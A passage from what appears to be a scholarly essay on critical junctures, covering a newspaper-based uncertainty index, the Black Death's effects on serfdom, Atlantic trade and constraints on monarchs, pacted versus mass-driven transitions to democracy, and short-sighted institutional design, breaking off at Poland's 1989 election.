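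Share prices are harder to fake, because investors lose money when they are wrong. They can reveal expectations about politics when a company's value depends on who governs, as the United Fruit Company's did in Guatemala before the 1954 coup. Archived prices are one of the few records of past expectations that hindsight cannot alter.

Newspapers are another such record. In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model classifier to find reporting that treats the future of institutions as uncertain. They applied it to 11.95 million articles in *The Times* of London from 1800 to 2019, concentrating on the years after 1900. Their index is high in some periods when no formal change followed, as it should be if it includes near misses. It also signalled the First World War earlier than established measures of geopolitical and economic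 risk did. They report that institutional uncertainty in Britain and the United States is now as high as it was in the early 1940s.

An index based on reporters' worries will still miss junctures that worried nobody. Article 177, for example, would hardly have registered in 1957. False alarms are harder to count, because counting them requires an agreed list of true junctures, and scholars disagree about whether near misses belong on it.

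If junctures are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that five years in a century are true junctures for a given institution, and that a detector catches four of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 95 years. It would flag 13 or 14 years, of which four would be junctures. A flagged year would therefore have about a 30 per cent chance of being a juncture, compared with 5 per cent for a year chosen at random.

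## The Black Death and Atlantic trade

The Black Death, an outbreak of bubonic plague, killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europeans from 1347 to 1351. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made it a leading example of a critical juncture, but they use the term differently from Capoccia and Kelemen. In the definition Capoccia quotes, a juncture is a "major event or confluence of factors" that disrupts the balance of political and economic power in a nation. When the same event strikes several nations at once, it magnifies small differences between their institutions, and the nations then diverge.

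The same shock can have opposite effects in different places. In an invented example, lords need a strength of 30 to keep their peasants from leaving. Western lords have 45 and eastern lords have 55, so both keep their peasants. If a plague then makes workers so valuable that lords need 50, western lords lose control and eastern lords keep it. The ten-point gap affects the outcome only after the plague.

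### Plague and serfdom

In 1347 many European peasants were serfs, who owed a lord unpaid work and could not leave without his permission. The plague killed workers but left fields, mills and ploughs intact, so lords had to compete for the survivors. A serf with a harsh lord could flee to another estate or to a town, where an employer who needed workers would hire him without asking much about his past. Lords could either offer better terms or spend more on preventing escape.

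English landowners tried to hold wages down by law. An ordinance of 1349 and the Statute of Labourers of 1351 fixed pay at roughly its pre-plague level, made people without land or a trade accept work on those terms, and punished workers who left early. Justices fined thousands of people. But employers broke the law too, because a lord who obeyed it could lose his harvesters to one who did not. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a labourer's wage bought about twice as much as it had before the plague. Anger at the wage laws contributed to the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, whose leaders demanded an end to serfdom. Richard II agreed, but broke his promise once the revolt had collapsed. Serfdom faded over the next century anyway, as lords accepted rent in place of labour.

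*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026), which compares AI to the plague, says that eastern lords capped workers' pay while western lords did not. Western lords did try to cap pay, as the English laws show, but they could not enforce the caps.

In eastern Europe lords eventually succeeded. One of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples is Mecklenburg, in north-eastern Germany, where peasants owed a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600. Acemoglu and Robinson trace the difference between east and west to conditions before the plague. Eastern lords were slightly better organised and held larger blocks of land, and eastern towns were weaker, so runaway peasants had fewer places to go.

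The historian Robert Brenner had used the same contrast in 1976 to attack explanations based on population. He argued that population decline could not by itself explain either freedom in the west or bondage in the east, because it preceded both. He thought the result depended on the power of lords and peasants as classes. Villagers in western Germany had long managed their common land together and had won the right to choose their own officials. East of the river Elbe, settlers had founded newer villages under the direction of lords and had less practice in acting together. Brenner also noted that French peasants came out of these struggles with secure land, whereas English peasants gained their freedom but lost much of the land to large farms.

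Brenner agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that the plague did not determine the result, but they disagree about how much weaker eastern peasants already were than western ones. If the gap was already large, as Brenner thought, the plague would have added little to it.

Eastern lords imposed their heaviest demands about two centuries after 1347, which is a problem for any account that starts in that year. The Polish parliament severely restricted peasants' movement in 1496, and a Russian law code permanently bound peasants to their estates in 1649. By then western cities were buying large quantities of Baltic grain, which gave lords near the rivers a new reason to want unpaid labour. Acemoglu and Robinson can answer that landowners in England and western Germany also sold grain without restoring serfdom, so the export trade cannot be the whole cause. But if eastern peasants in 1500 owed only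 a few days' work a year, Acemoglu and Robinson still need evidence that these peasants' position had become weaker than that of western peasants between 1350 and 1500.

### German districts and the size of the shock

In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Gingerich and Vogler (2021) compared places that the plague struck with different force, whereas the argument so far treats it as one shock that struck everyone alike. The plague killed between half and two-thirds of Bremen's people but only about a tenth of Nuremberg's. It hit much of western and south-western Germany badly, while many eastern towns almost escaped.

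Earlier researchers disagreed about whether scarce labour frees workers or leads lords to coerce them more. Gingerich and Vogler think it depends on how many people die. Lords who want low wages must agree not to hire one another's workers. If a worker brings in grain worth 10 pence and the lords have agreed to pay 4, a lord who secretly offers 5 gains 5 pence for each worker he lures away. If deaths raise the worker's value to 20 pence, he gains 15, and a neighbour who keeps to the agreement may lose his crop for lack of workers. Guarding workers also costs more per head when there are fewer of them. After a mild outbreak, the lords can maintain their agreement and hold on to their serfs.

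Gingerich and Vogler measured each place's exposure by adding up the death rates of recorded outbreaks around it, giving distant ones less weight. They included surrounding outbreaks because workers move. If only one town lost its people, newcomers would soon replace them and wages would fall back. Each outbreak's weight is (1 − d)^k, where d is distance on a scale from 0 to 1 and a higher k makes the weight fall faster. With k at 3, an outbreak that killed half a town adds 0.36 to the score at a distance of 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.5. With k at 15, it adds 0.10 at 0.1 and practically nothing at 0.5. They used five values of k, from 3 to 15, to check that the results did not depend on the choice.

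They then estimated how later outcomes varied with the score. Because the plague travelled along trade routes, they adjusted for medieval urban density, elevation, and distance from ports, rivers, the sea and trading cities. The table gives the difference in each outcome associated with a score one standard deviation above the average.

| Outcome | Places compared | Average | Where the plague score was higher |
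|---|---|---|---|
| Town began electing officials, 1300–1500 | 325 towns | about 14% of towns | about 22% of towns |
| Large estates as a share of farms, 1816 | 267 Prussian counties | 1.7% | 0.9 to 1.4 points lower |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 382 districts | about 15.5% | 10.6 to 14.1 points lower |
| Nazi vote, 1930 | about 3,350 towns | 18.4% | 1.7 to 2.8 points lower |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | about 1,040 counties | 38.7% | 3.4 to 8.8 points lower |

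Where lords lost control of labour, farms stayed smaller and more towns began to choose mayors or councils, though usually only men with property could vote. When mass elections came, fewer voters there depended on a landlord for work, and fewer supported the Conservative Party, which defended the privileges of landed families. Gingerich and Vogler think the resulting habits of deference or independence still affected voting in the Weimar Republic.

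This is better evidence of a long legacy than most accounts offer because it includes stages between the plague and the Weimar elections, though the evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. The town elections fit the theory, but when Gingerich and Vogler added a full set of controls, they had data for only 86 towns, and two of their five versions of the score were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Their next measurement is from 1816, three centuries later, and they cover the gap with a historical account of serfdom in individual principalities. By 1930 the score alone accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the Nazi vote between towns. The main estimates for Weimar also leave out religion, although Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote for Hitler and were concentrated in the west and south.

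The harder problem is that Conservative support was concentrated in one region. The party averaged more than 10 per cent of the vote in only 27 of the empire's 67 government districts, most of them in the north-east. Anything else that set the lands east of the Elbe apart, including the newer villages that Brenner described and the rule of the Prussian kings, would produce a similar pattern. Gingerich and Vogler therefore added controls for Prussia and for the share of Catholics, and in another test compared places within the same broad areas. They report that the 1871 results held. Such tests matter because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways. The economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that, for this reason, a randomly generated map pattern predicted the modern outcome about as well as the supposed historical cause in many studies that link the distant past to the present.

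If Gingerich and Vogler are right, their findings support the plague's importance but make it a weaker example of magnification. They tested differences in the size of the shock, not in earlier institutions. If eastern lords kept their serfs because fewer serfs died, a small earlier advantage for those lords isn't needed to explain the outcome. Pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 countries, analysed by Adam Izdebski and colleagues in a 2022 paper, supports the view that the shock was uneven. Pollen can reveal abandoned farmland because the fields turn into pasture and then woodland. Farming shrank sharply in south-western Germany, France and Scandinavia, but continued or even grew across much of central and eastern Europe.

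### The Atlantic and the limits on kings

Acemoglu and Robinson's other main example, Atlantic trade, does include a measure of earlier institutions. In the 1490s Spanish and Portuguese expeditions opened sea routes to the Americas and round Africa to Asia. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson asked why these routes enriched some of the countries that used them much more than others.

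"The Rise of Europe" relies mostly on urbanisation, the share of people living in towns that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some point before 1800, because estimates of income before 1820 are little better than guesses. In the five countries most involved in Atlantic trade and colonies (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain), the share rose from 10.1 per cent in 1500 to 24.5 per cent in 1850, while in the rest of western Europe it rose from 11.4 to 17 per cent. Allowing for the five traders' growth cuts western Europe's lead over eastern Europe from 6.9 percentage points to 2.9. The traders had no significant advantage before 1500, which counts against the idea that they were already on course to become rich.

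Town growth largely fits this explanation. By 1800 Atlantic ports had grown about 120 per cent more than other cities since the fourteenth century, whereas Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland towns. The pattern held when Acemoglu and colleagues replaced the list of five Atlantic trading countries with the length of each country's Atlantic coast relative to its area, which no government chose. It also held when they excluded Britain, though the estimates fell by about half.

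Trading profits were too small to explain this growth directly, since commerce with the rest of the world was less than 4 per cent of western Europe's output before 1800. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the money mattered because of who received it. English profits from Atlantic trade, privateering, the slave trade and plantations rose from about £40,000 a year between the late 1570s and the 1590s to about £200,000 a year in the first half of the seventeenth century. In 1640 Charles I had to recall Parliament because he needed about £300,000 for a war with Scotland. The Earl of Warwick made at least £50,000 from privateering in one year, enough to pay about two thousand soldiers for a year, and he used his fortune and naval experience against the king in the Civil War. In 1688 merchants gave William of Orange perhaps £800,000 for his campaign to replace James II. Through these conflicts,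 Parliament won firm limits on the crown's power to tax and grant monopolies.

Dutch merchants fought a foreign ruler, the Habsburg king of Spain. Holland, the richest Dutch province, paid 960,000 guilders towards the war in 1579 and five million in 1599, as trade expanded and tax revenue per head grew. In 1609 Philip III offered peace and independence if the Dutch withdrew from the Indies. Dutch leaders could not accept, because many had invested heavily in the East India Company.

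In Spain and Portugal the crown controlled the new trade from the start. Portuguese law required all spices to pass through a royal house in Lisbon, and Spain ran its colonial trade through a similar office in Seville. In England, Parliament blocked many attempts by Tudor and Stuart monarchs to grant trading monopolies, so more of the profit went to merchants with no tie to the court. France was an intermediate case. Protestant merchants there grew rich from the Atlantic, but Louis XIII besieged their stronghold at La Rochelle, Louis XIV outlawed their church, and the crown took over much of the overseas trade.

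To test this account, Acemoglu and colleagues scored each country from 1 to 7 on how far other bodies restrained its ruler, and averaged the scores for 1400 and 1500. They estimated whether Atlantic trade raised urbanisation more in countries with higher initial scores. Where the score was 1, growing trade brought no gain in urbanisation. Each additional point raised the urbanisation rate by 0.021 times the increase in the logarithm of Atlantic voyages, which rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800. The estimated gain for a country with a score of 3, such as the Netherlands, was therefore 0.021 × 2 × 3.74, or about 15.7 percentage points, larger than for a country with a score of 1. Venice and Genoa also restrained their rulers, but they lacked easy access to the Atlantic and did not share in the growth.

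### How good is the evidence on early institutions?

The scores for the centuries before 1800 come mainly from a one-volume encyclopaedia of world history. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that others might score particular years differently, but they think nobody disputes the broad contrast between absolutist Spain and the Netherlands or England once they had restrained their rulers. They also tried a score based on merchants' legal protection, to account for countries like Poland, where nobles restrained the king but merchants gained little from it. The results were similar.

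Their argument requires institutions to have differed already in 1500, but the contrast they describe as undisputed dates from the seventeenth century. António Henriques and Nuno Palma (2023) compared England with Castile and Portugal on how often parliaments met, how often rulers levied extraordinary taxes or debased the coinage, and what interest they paid on debt. They found no evidence that Spanish and Portuguese institutions were worse than England's until at least the English Civil War. An earlier count of parliamentary sessions by Jan Luiten van Zanden, Eltjo Buringh and Maarten Bosker is consistent with this. It shows that after 1500 parliaments met less often in southern Europe and more often in England and the Netherlands. If both studies are right, the institutional difference that Atlantic trade was supposed to magnify appeared largely while that trade was growing.

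The number of independent cases is also small. The main estimates use 192 observations, but these cover 24 countries at eight dates, and only five of the countries are Atlantic traders. The estimated effect of early limits on rulers depends on how England and the Netherlands differed from the other three, and these were also the two where Protestants held power. Acemoglu and colleagues checked religion, wars, Roman heritage and latitude, none of which removed the advantage of Atlantic traders. Protestant countries gained 4.5 points of urbanisation, compared with 8.4 for the traders. But the religion check covers the traders as a group, and five countries cannot show whether the gains from trade depended on limited monarchy or Protestant government.

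The links between money and politics are clearer for Atlantic trade than for the Black Death, since historians can name the merchants and count the payments, but they still disagree about what those merchants were fighting for. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some historians explain the English Civil War by religion or by aristocrats trying to recover lost power.

### Was either a critical juncture?

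The plague supports Capoccia's point that explanations like these leave little to people's choices. The response came from thousands of lords and peasants bargaining separately, and England's most deliberate decision of the period, to cap wages by law, failed. By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, the plague was a shock that changed the conditions for later choices. A few rulers did make such choices. In Catalonia, lords tightened their hold on peasants after the plague, until King Ferdinand ended the worst obligations in 1486, after two peasant wars.

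Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on small initial differences allows choice a larger role than they give it. On the invented scale, western lords scored 45, just short of the 50 they needed. Better-organised enforcement of the wage laws might have raised them above 50, and a successful revolt might have pushed eastern lords below it. A smaller initial gap is less likely to have decided the outcome on its own.

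The Atlantic case is too long to meet the strict definition of a critical juncture. About 190 years passed between the first voyages and the English settlement of 1689, and about 160 between the settlement and 1850, so the juncture would be longer than its legacy and its criticalness score slightly negative. Shorter episodes within it fit the definition much better. Philip II's decision to send forces into France after 1590 gave the Dutch the chance to win back territory, and William's invasion of England took a few weeks in the autumn of 1688. A storm drove William's fleet back to port on its first attempt. If the fleet had sunk, James II would probably have kept his throne for a time, but he would still have faced a rich merchant class and a Parliament that had already fought one king over taxation.

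## Elite pacts and mass mobilisation in transitions to democracy

After the plague, thousands of lords and peasants settled the future of serfdom in separate bargains. When a dictatorship breaks down, far fewer people can settle what replaces it, sometimes in a few meetings, though often with strikers and crowds outside. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued about whether the negotiators or the protesters make the decisive choices, and which of them found democracies that last.

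### What a pact is

O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) emphasise the role of negotiators in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*. They define a pact as an agreement in which a small set of rival leaders guarantee one another's vital interests. McFaul (2002) explains in *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* that such a deal takes some policies off the agenda, shares the benefits proportionately and excludes outsiders from the decisions. Pacts are usually made between the more flexible members of the regime and the moderate opposition. Officers might receive an amnesty and employers a promise that nobody will confiscate their property, while the opposition gets legal parties and an election.

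Pacts appeal to both sides because so much is unsettled during a transition. As the political scientist Terry Karl (1991) put it in *Getting to Democracy*, property rights, the army's role and the right to form unions are all suddenly in question. An election adds to the uncertainty, so the parties agree beforehand on what the winner may not change. Karl regards democracy as a second-best option that groups accept once they find that none of them can impose its first choice.

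Suppose that a general values keeping power at 100, a safe retirement at 60 and prison at 0. An opposition leader puts the same values on ruling alone, competing legally and exile. If each has an even chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 50 to each, and both prefer a deal in which the general retires safely and the opposition leader competes legally. Both accept this deal only when the general's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 per cent. Above that range the general refuses, and below it the opposition leader does. An amnesty that made retirement worth 80 to the general would raise the upper limit to 80 per cent. Uncertainty about who would win can also prevent a deal. If each believes that his own chance is 70 per cent, neither will sign, even though their forces are equal.

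### Spain after Franco

Francisco Franco died in November 1975, after ruling Spain since the civil war. King Juan Carlos, his chosen successor, appointed Adolfo Suárez, an official of the old regime, as prime minister the following July. Suárez persuaded Franco's own parliament to approve free elections. In April 1977 he legalised the Communist Party, whose leader accepted the monarchy.

Spain's elections of June 1977 left no party with a majority, and inflation was about 25 per cent. In October the main parties signed the Moncloa pacts. The Socialists and Communists agreed to limit wage rises to about 22 per cent, and the government promised tax reform and more social spending. In the same month parliament passed an amnesty that covered both Franco's political prisoners and his police and officials. Seven politicians, including a Communist and one of Franco's former ministers, then drafted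 a constitution, which 88 per cent of voters approved in 1978.

Spain's new democracy survived an attempted coup in 1981, and the Socialists took office peacefully the next year. The amnesty has also lasted. When the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an inquiry into killings under Franco, he was tried for ignoring the amnesty, though the Supreme Court acquitted him in 2012.

Suárez and his opponents chose the terms of Spain's Moncloa Pacts, but strikers had helped to rule out one of the alternatives. The illegal Workers' Commissions had organised strikes since the 1960s, and a wave of strikes in early 1976 helped to discredit the government's plan for a much more limited reform.

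### Venezuela's Punto Fijo

Acción Democrática, Venezuela's largest party, governed from 1945 with huge majorities and little regard for the other parties, the Church or employers, until the army overthrew it in 1948. The party learned from this what could happen without a pact. In January 1958 a general strike, street fighting and a revolt in the armed forces drove out the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez. Brewer-Carías (2022) writes in *El “Pacto de Punto Fijo” de 1958 como punto de partida* that no country in Latin America then had a weaker democratic tradition.

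In October 1958, Acción Democrática and its rivals COPEI and Unión Republicana Democrática signed the Pact of Punto Fijo, which committed them to respect the coming election, share the cabinet whoever won, and follow a common programme. Acción Democrática also gave up part of its hold over the unions and ministries, which Karl thinks gave weaker parties a reason to support the system. Employers received assurances about property. According to *Venezuela*, a study of conservative influence there, business leaders intervened against the military at key moments because the pacts protected their interests.

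The signatories left out the Communists, who had helped to organise the January rising. Within a few years, Communists and young radicals from Acción Democrática were fighting a guerrilla war. Buxton (2017) describes the transition as smooth and says its apparent success shaped how academics thought about pacts, but the transition was smooth mainly for those inside the agreement. The agreement worked well for them. COPEI won the presidency in 1968 and took over peacefully, and in every presidential election from 1973 to 1988 the two main parties' candidates shared at least 85 per cent of the vote.

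Oil revenue paid for much of this, so governments could spend more on workers without taxing the rich heavily. In her working paper *Petroleum and Political Pacts*, Karl warned that pacts have a conservative bias and that Venezuela had frozen its political arrangements while its economy kept changing. Oil money could relieve the strain only until prices fell in the 1980s. In 1989 a rise in bus fares set off riots in which soldiers killed hundreds of people, and in 1992 Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez attempted a coup. He won the presidency in 1998 by campaigning against the old parties, and replaced the constitution a year later.

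Karl's warning proved right, but her general prediction that "frozen" democracies would be the least durable fits Venezuela less well, because its democracy lasted forty years, a long time for a Latin American democracy founded in the 1950s. Its collapse also does not show whether the pact or the oil was at fault. One relevant difference from Spain may be how long the arrangements lasted. Spain's Moncloa wage deal covered little more than a year, and after 1982 a party with a majority governed alone. In Venezuela the parties went on dividing jobs in the courts, unions and public agencies long after the emergency that had justified the practice.

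### Portugal's revolution

Portugal's dictatorship, in power since 1926, fell on 25 April 1974, when junior officers tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa seized Lisbon and crowds came out to join them. Over the next nineteen months workers expelled managers, landless labourers occupied roughly a million hectares in the south, and the government nationalised the banks. Moderate parties won the election of April 1975, and in November moderate officers put down a revolt by radical soldiers. The constitution of 1976 declared the nationalisations irreversible and let a council of officers block laws.

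The sociologist Robert Fishman compared Spain and Portugal because they had much in common apart from how they became democracies. Both were Catholic countries with long right-wing dictatorships, became democracies within a few years of each other, and joined the European Community in 1986. Spanish reformers changed the regime through its own laws, while Portugal had a social revolution that also upset hierarchies in workplaces, schools and the army. Fishman argues that Portuguese politicians have since treated protesters as legitimate participants in democratic debate, while Spanish politicians more often hold that only election winners speak for the public.

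Events during the euro crisis fit his argument. In September 2012 hundreds of thousands of Portuguese marched against a plan to shift social security costs from employers to workers, and the government dropped it within about ten days. That same month, Spanish police kept demonstrators away from parliament in Madrid, where the criminal code punishes protest that disrupts a sitting. But Spain also had armed Basque separatists and memories of a civil war, and either could have made officials warier of crowds. A comparison of two countries cannot separate their influence from that of the mode of transition.

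### Does the way in decide what follows?

Karl offered a general theory of such differences, classifying transitions by whether elites or masses drove them and whether they relied on force or compromise.

| Mode of transition | Main actors and method | Examples | What Karl expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Elites, force | Brazil in the 1980s | A conservative democracy that resists further reform |
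| Pact | Elites, compromise | Venezuela and Colombia from 1958 | Organised interests bargaining with the state |
| Reform | Masses, compromise | Guatemala 1944–54, Chile 1970–73 | Competitive majority rule, often overthrown |
| Revolution | Masses, force | Mexico, Cuba | Lasting domination by one group |

In 1990 Terry Lynn Karl wrote that no stable democracy had yet come from a transition in which mass actors gained control, even briefly, over traditional ruling classes. Portugal was already a possible counterexample, since it had been a constitutional democracy for fourteen years. A defender of the claim could answer that Portuguese party leaders signed pacts with military officers before the elections of 1975 and 1976. But this answer makes pacts and mass mobilisation overlapping categories, because Portugal's revolution included pacts and strikes helped bring about Spain's. Karl thought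 that democracies had the best prospects when leaders compromised and well-organised groups took as large a part as possible.

Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, proposed that the mode of transition can have lasting effects because it shapes which elites compete afterwards, which rules they write, and whether the losers accept those rules. In Chile the opposition beat General Augusto Pinochet in a plebiscite in 1988, but had to work within his constitution of 1980. He remained army commander until 1998, nine senators were appointed, and the electoral law favoured the right. Brazil's old rulers accepted democracy more readily, and many joined the main opposition party. That weakened the reformers who were writing the new constitution, and by 1990 nineteen parties sat in the lower house. Munck and Leff trace Brazil's later deadlocks between president and congress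 to the same process that made its transition relatively easy.

McFaul counted only eight liberal democracies by 2002 among the 28 states that had abandoned communism, and he argued that pacts had produced none of them. Poland's rulers did negotiate an election law in 1989, but it helped to bring them down within months. In his account, democracy came fastest where democrats were much stronger than the old regime, and dictatorship followed where they were much weaker. Evenly matched sides fought on instead of compromising, as in Russia, where President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building in 1993. The even balance that Karl expected to produce a bargain may do so only when both sides recognise it. The balance of power did not explain every case, and McFaul had to add territorial disputes and closeness to western Europe to account for the exceptions.

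### What the counts show

In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar analysed 112 new democracies in 80 countries over half a century and found that those that followed longer unarmed protest were more likely to survive. He estimated how the risk of breakdown varied with the length of protest before each transition. Kadivar was answering Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1984 that lasting democracies "have seldom, if ever, been instituted by mass popular actors". Kadivar argues that people cannot sustain protest for years without building organisations, which later supply leaders and can hold a government to account. In South Africa, for instance, unions and neighbourhood associations grew into national organisations during the struggles of the 1980s.

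Kadivar, Adaner Usmani and Benjamin Bradlow report in *The Long March*, a working paper, that prolonged unarmed mobilisation is also associated with deeper democracy, on measures that include fair elections, civil liberties and equal influence. But *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of Kadivar's later book, criticises him for not explaining why some countries with only short mobilisation have had durable democracies. Portugal is arguably one of them, since its dictatorship fell before the crowds had organised.

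Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) compared 323 unarmed and armed campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 per cent of the unarmed campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the armed ones. Five years after a successful campaign, the chance that the country was a democracy was 57 per cent if the campaign had been unarmed and under 6 per cent if it had been armed. These figures count against revolution by force, but they don't compare protest with pacts. They also depend on coding, because many campaigns mix peaceful marches with riots, and reclassifying even a few can change the conclusions.

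Many transitions involve no mass protest. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the transitions of 1980 to 2000 and found that conflict between elites and poorer groups contributed to just over half of them. In the others, divisions among the rulers or pressure from abroad mattered more. Daniel Treisman has since found that many rulers allowed democracy through miscalculation. The list of transitions is also uncertain. In *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) compared two widely used datasets and found that only 36 of the 65 transitions in one also appeared in the other within two years. They judged that 21 of the 65 produced at best a semi-democracy whose rulers tilted elections in their favour.

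The hardest problem with Kadivar's finding is selection, since strong oppositions may be better both at protesting for years and at defending democracy afterwards. In a hypothetical set of 100 new democracies, half have strong oppositions and half have weak ones. Democracy survives in 80 per cent of the strong half and 40 per cent of the weak half, regardless of protest. Long protests precede the transition in 40 of the 50 strong cases and 10 of the 50 weak ones. Then 36 of the 50 democracies with long protests survive, or 72 per cent, compared with 24 of the other 50, or 48 per cent. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the strength of the oppositions, because protest has no effect on survival in this example.

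Kadivar can answer that protest made the oppositions strong. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know which organisations existed before the protests began. South Africa partly supports both, because the African National Congress was founded in 1912, but the United Democratic Front, which coordinated much of the protest inside the country, was founded only in 1983. A dataset of new democracies also omits every long campaign that failed to produce one. Income also affects whether democracies survive. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy had collapsed above an income of $6,055 per head, Argentina's level in 1975, so the survival of Spain's democracy may owe less to the Moncloa Pacts than their admirers think.

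South Africa's transition combined mass protest with an elite pact. Long protest had pushed the government to negotiate, and the pact's guarantees made it easier for the government to give up power. The interim constitution of 1993 entitled every party with at least 5 per cent of the seats to cabinet posts for five years, and negotiators promised white civil servants that they would keep their jobs. A study that labels each country either "pacted" or "mass-driven" would leave out one of these two causes.

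### A temporary advantage

Karl was pessimistic about mass movements, but she expected more room for them once the Cold War ended. She thought that many had failed in Latin America because the US government and local armies saw them as Soviet proxies, as in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of mobilisation changes over time.

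One study used data on undemocratic countries from 1900 to 2019 to estimate how a country's yearly chance of becoming an electoral democracy depended on whether a pro-democracy campaign with at least 1,000 participants was under way or had ended within the previous two years. The estimates controlled for income, population and the age of the dictatorship. Mobilisation raised the chance of a transition over the whole period, but the effect was clear only from the early 1980s to about 2014 and peaked just before 2000. For most of the period before the early 1980s, protest was more reliably followed by a coup attempt or a change of leader than by democracy.

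The peak does not depend on a few famous cases, since more than 20 successful campaigns would have to become failures before it noticeably flattened. The later decline is less certain, because changing about ten failures to successes would largely remove it. Karl's condition explains part of the timing, though the rise began several years before the Cold War ended. The condition does not explain the decline. Dahl and colleagues find that protest location, movement type and the use of repression do not account for the change, and they suspect that rulers' incentives and the international climate matter more.

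Their study is about whether countries become democratic, and Kadivar's is about whether new democracies survive, so the findings are compatible. Together they suggest that Karl's 1990 rule and the optimism about protest that replaced it each described a particular period.

Bangladesh's transition, which is too recent for either dataset, combines the two routes. Student-led protests drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. In October 2025 most of the large parties signed a charter of constitutional reforms, but the party that the student leaders had founded refused to sign at the time, and Hasina's own party had no part in it. Venezuela's experience suggests that what the excluded groups do next will matter.

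### How long the mark lasts

Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo (2018) found that more than two-thirds of the countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under constitutions written by the departing regime. These democracies tended to redistribute less income and rarely punished former rulers. But the constitutions also helped persuade the old elite to leave, so researchers cannot assume that these countries would have become fairer democracies without them, or democracies at all.

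Albertus and Menaldo also found that such constitutions can change once the old elite weakens or its leaders die. Munck and Leff had likewise said that the legacies of a transition are not permanent, and later changes in Chile support this view. Pinochet gave up command of the army in 1998, and in 2005 congress abolished the appointed senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. A proportional system replaced Pinochet's electoral system in time for the 2017 elections. But the much-amended 1980 constitution remains in force, because voters rejected a replacement from the left in 2022 and another from the right in 2023.

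Portugal's formal rules did not last as long. Parliament abolished the officers' council in 1982 and allowed privatisation in 1989, so little of the revolutionary constitution survived its first fifteen years. If Fishman is right, the revolution had a more lasting effect on how politicians respond to demonstrations.

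## Institutions designed for the short term

The officers who wrote themselves a veto into Portugal's 1976 constitution lost it six years later, and Pinochet's constitution provided for the plebiscite that ended his presidency. Increasing returns can explain why a rule lasts, but a rule can last without doing what its founders wanted. Pierson's *The Limits of Design* (2000) criticizes functional explanations on this ground, because they infer founders' purposes from an institution's effects. That inference works only if the founders chose the institution for its results, cared about long-term results and could foresee them.

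### Why founders misjudge their own rules

Founders may choose a rule because it looks proper. Sociologists have found that very different countries adopt similar organisations, which suggests that governments often want legitimacy more than results. Borrowed rules can work badly in their new setting. Liberia's constitution of 1847 closely followed the American one, yet a single party held the presidency from 1878 until a coup in 1980.

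Even founders who want results may care only about early ones. Pierson cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of American public pensions because they would be somebody else's problem in 2010. A gain of 50 that arrives in twenty years is worth about 28 today to a planner who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, but only about 1.3 to a politician who discounts it by 20 per cent because he may well be out of office by then. Short horizons can also help a reform pass. In 1983, with the pension fund nearly empty, Congress raised the pension age from 65 to 67 but postponed the change until the next century, and few voters minded a cost so far away.

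Faguet (2025), in *Complexity in Institutional Reform*, argues that politicians who ignore the distant future embrace institutional reform all over the world because it serves private goals that they often leave unstated. Such politicians might otherwise be expected to leave institutions alone, since reform is disruptive and its effects are hard to predict.

Some arrangements lengthen politicians' time horizons. A party leader close to retirement still needs the support of younger colleagues, who will inherit the party and can insist that he protect its future. Pierson accepts that this works in settled organisations, but thinks it often works poorly or not at all when people are writing major new rules, because the organisations that would restrain them are weak. Far-sighted design is therefore less likely at critical junctures, although the choices made then last longest.

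Founders who do look ahead can still be wrong. People give too much weight to recent and dramatic events, so Pierson expects founders to guard against the last disaster. Canada's founders, who had just watched the American Civil War, wanted a strong central government. They left the provinces in charge of matters that seemed minor in 1867, such as hospitals and schools. These became some of government's most important responsibilities when governments began to spend heavily on welfare, and Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

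A rule can also pass to people whose aims differ from those of its founders. The framers of the American constitution let state legislatures choose senators, who were supposed to speak for their states. Senators preferred independence and gradually escaped the legislatures' control, and in 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. If founders entrench a rule because they fear such successors, they also make it harder for themselves to fix.

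### Poland's election of 1989

In 1988, strikes and shortages convinced Poland's communist leaders that they could not reform the economy alone. They hoped that Solidarity, the trade union they had banned in 1982, would support what the historian Gregory Domber calls "painful measures", particularly on prices (quoted in Treisman 2020, *Democracy by mistake*). Solidarity mainly wanted to be legal again. The two sides negotiated a classic elite pact at round-table talks between February and April 1989, in which Solidarity accepted an only partly free election in return for legalization.

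| Seats | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sejm (lower house), 299 of 460 | Reserved for the communists and their allied parties | The coalition filled all 299, but 33 of its 35 best-known candidates lost |
| Sejm, the other 161 | Open to candidates from outside those parties | Solidarity won all 161 |
| Senate, all 100 | Open to anyone, with two or three seats per province | Solidarity won 99 |

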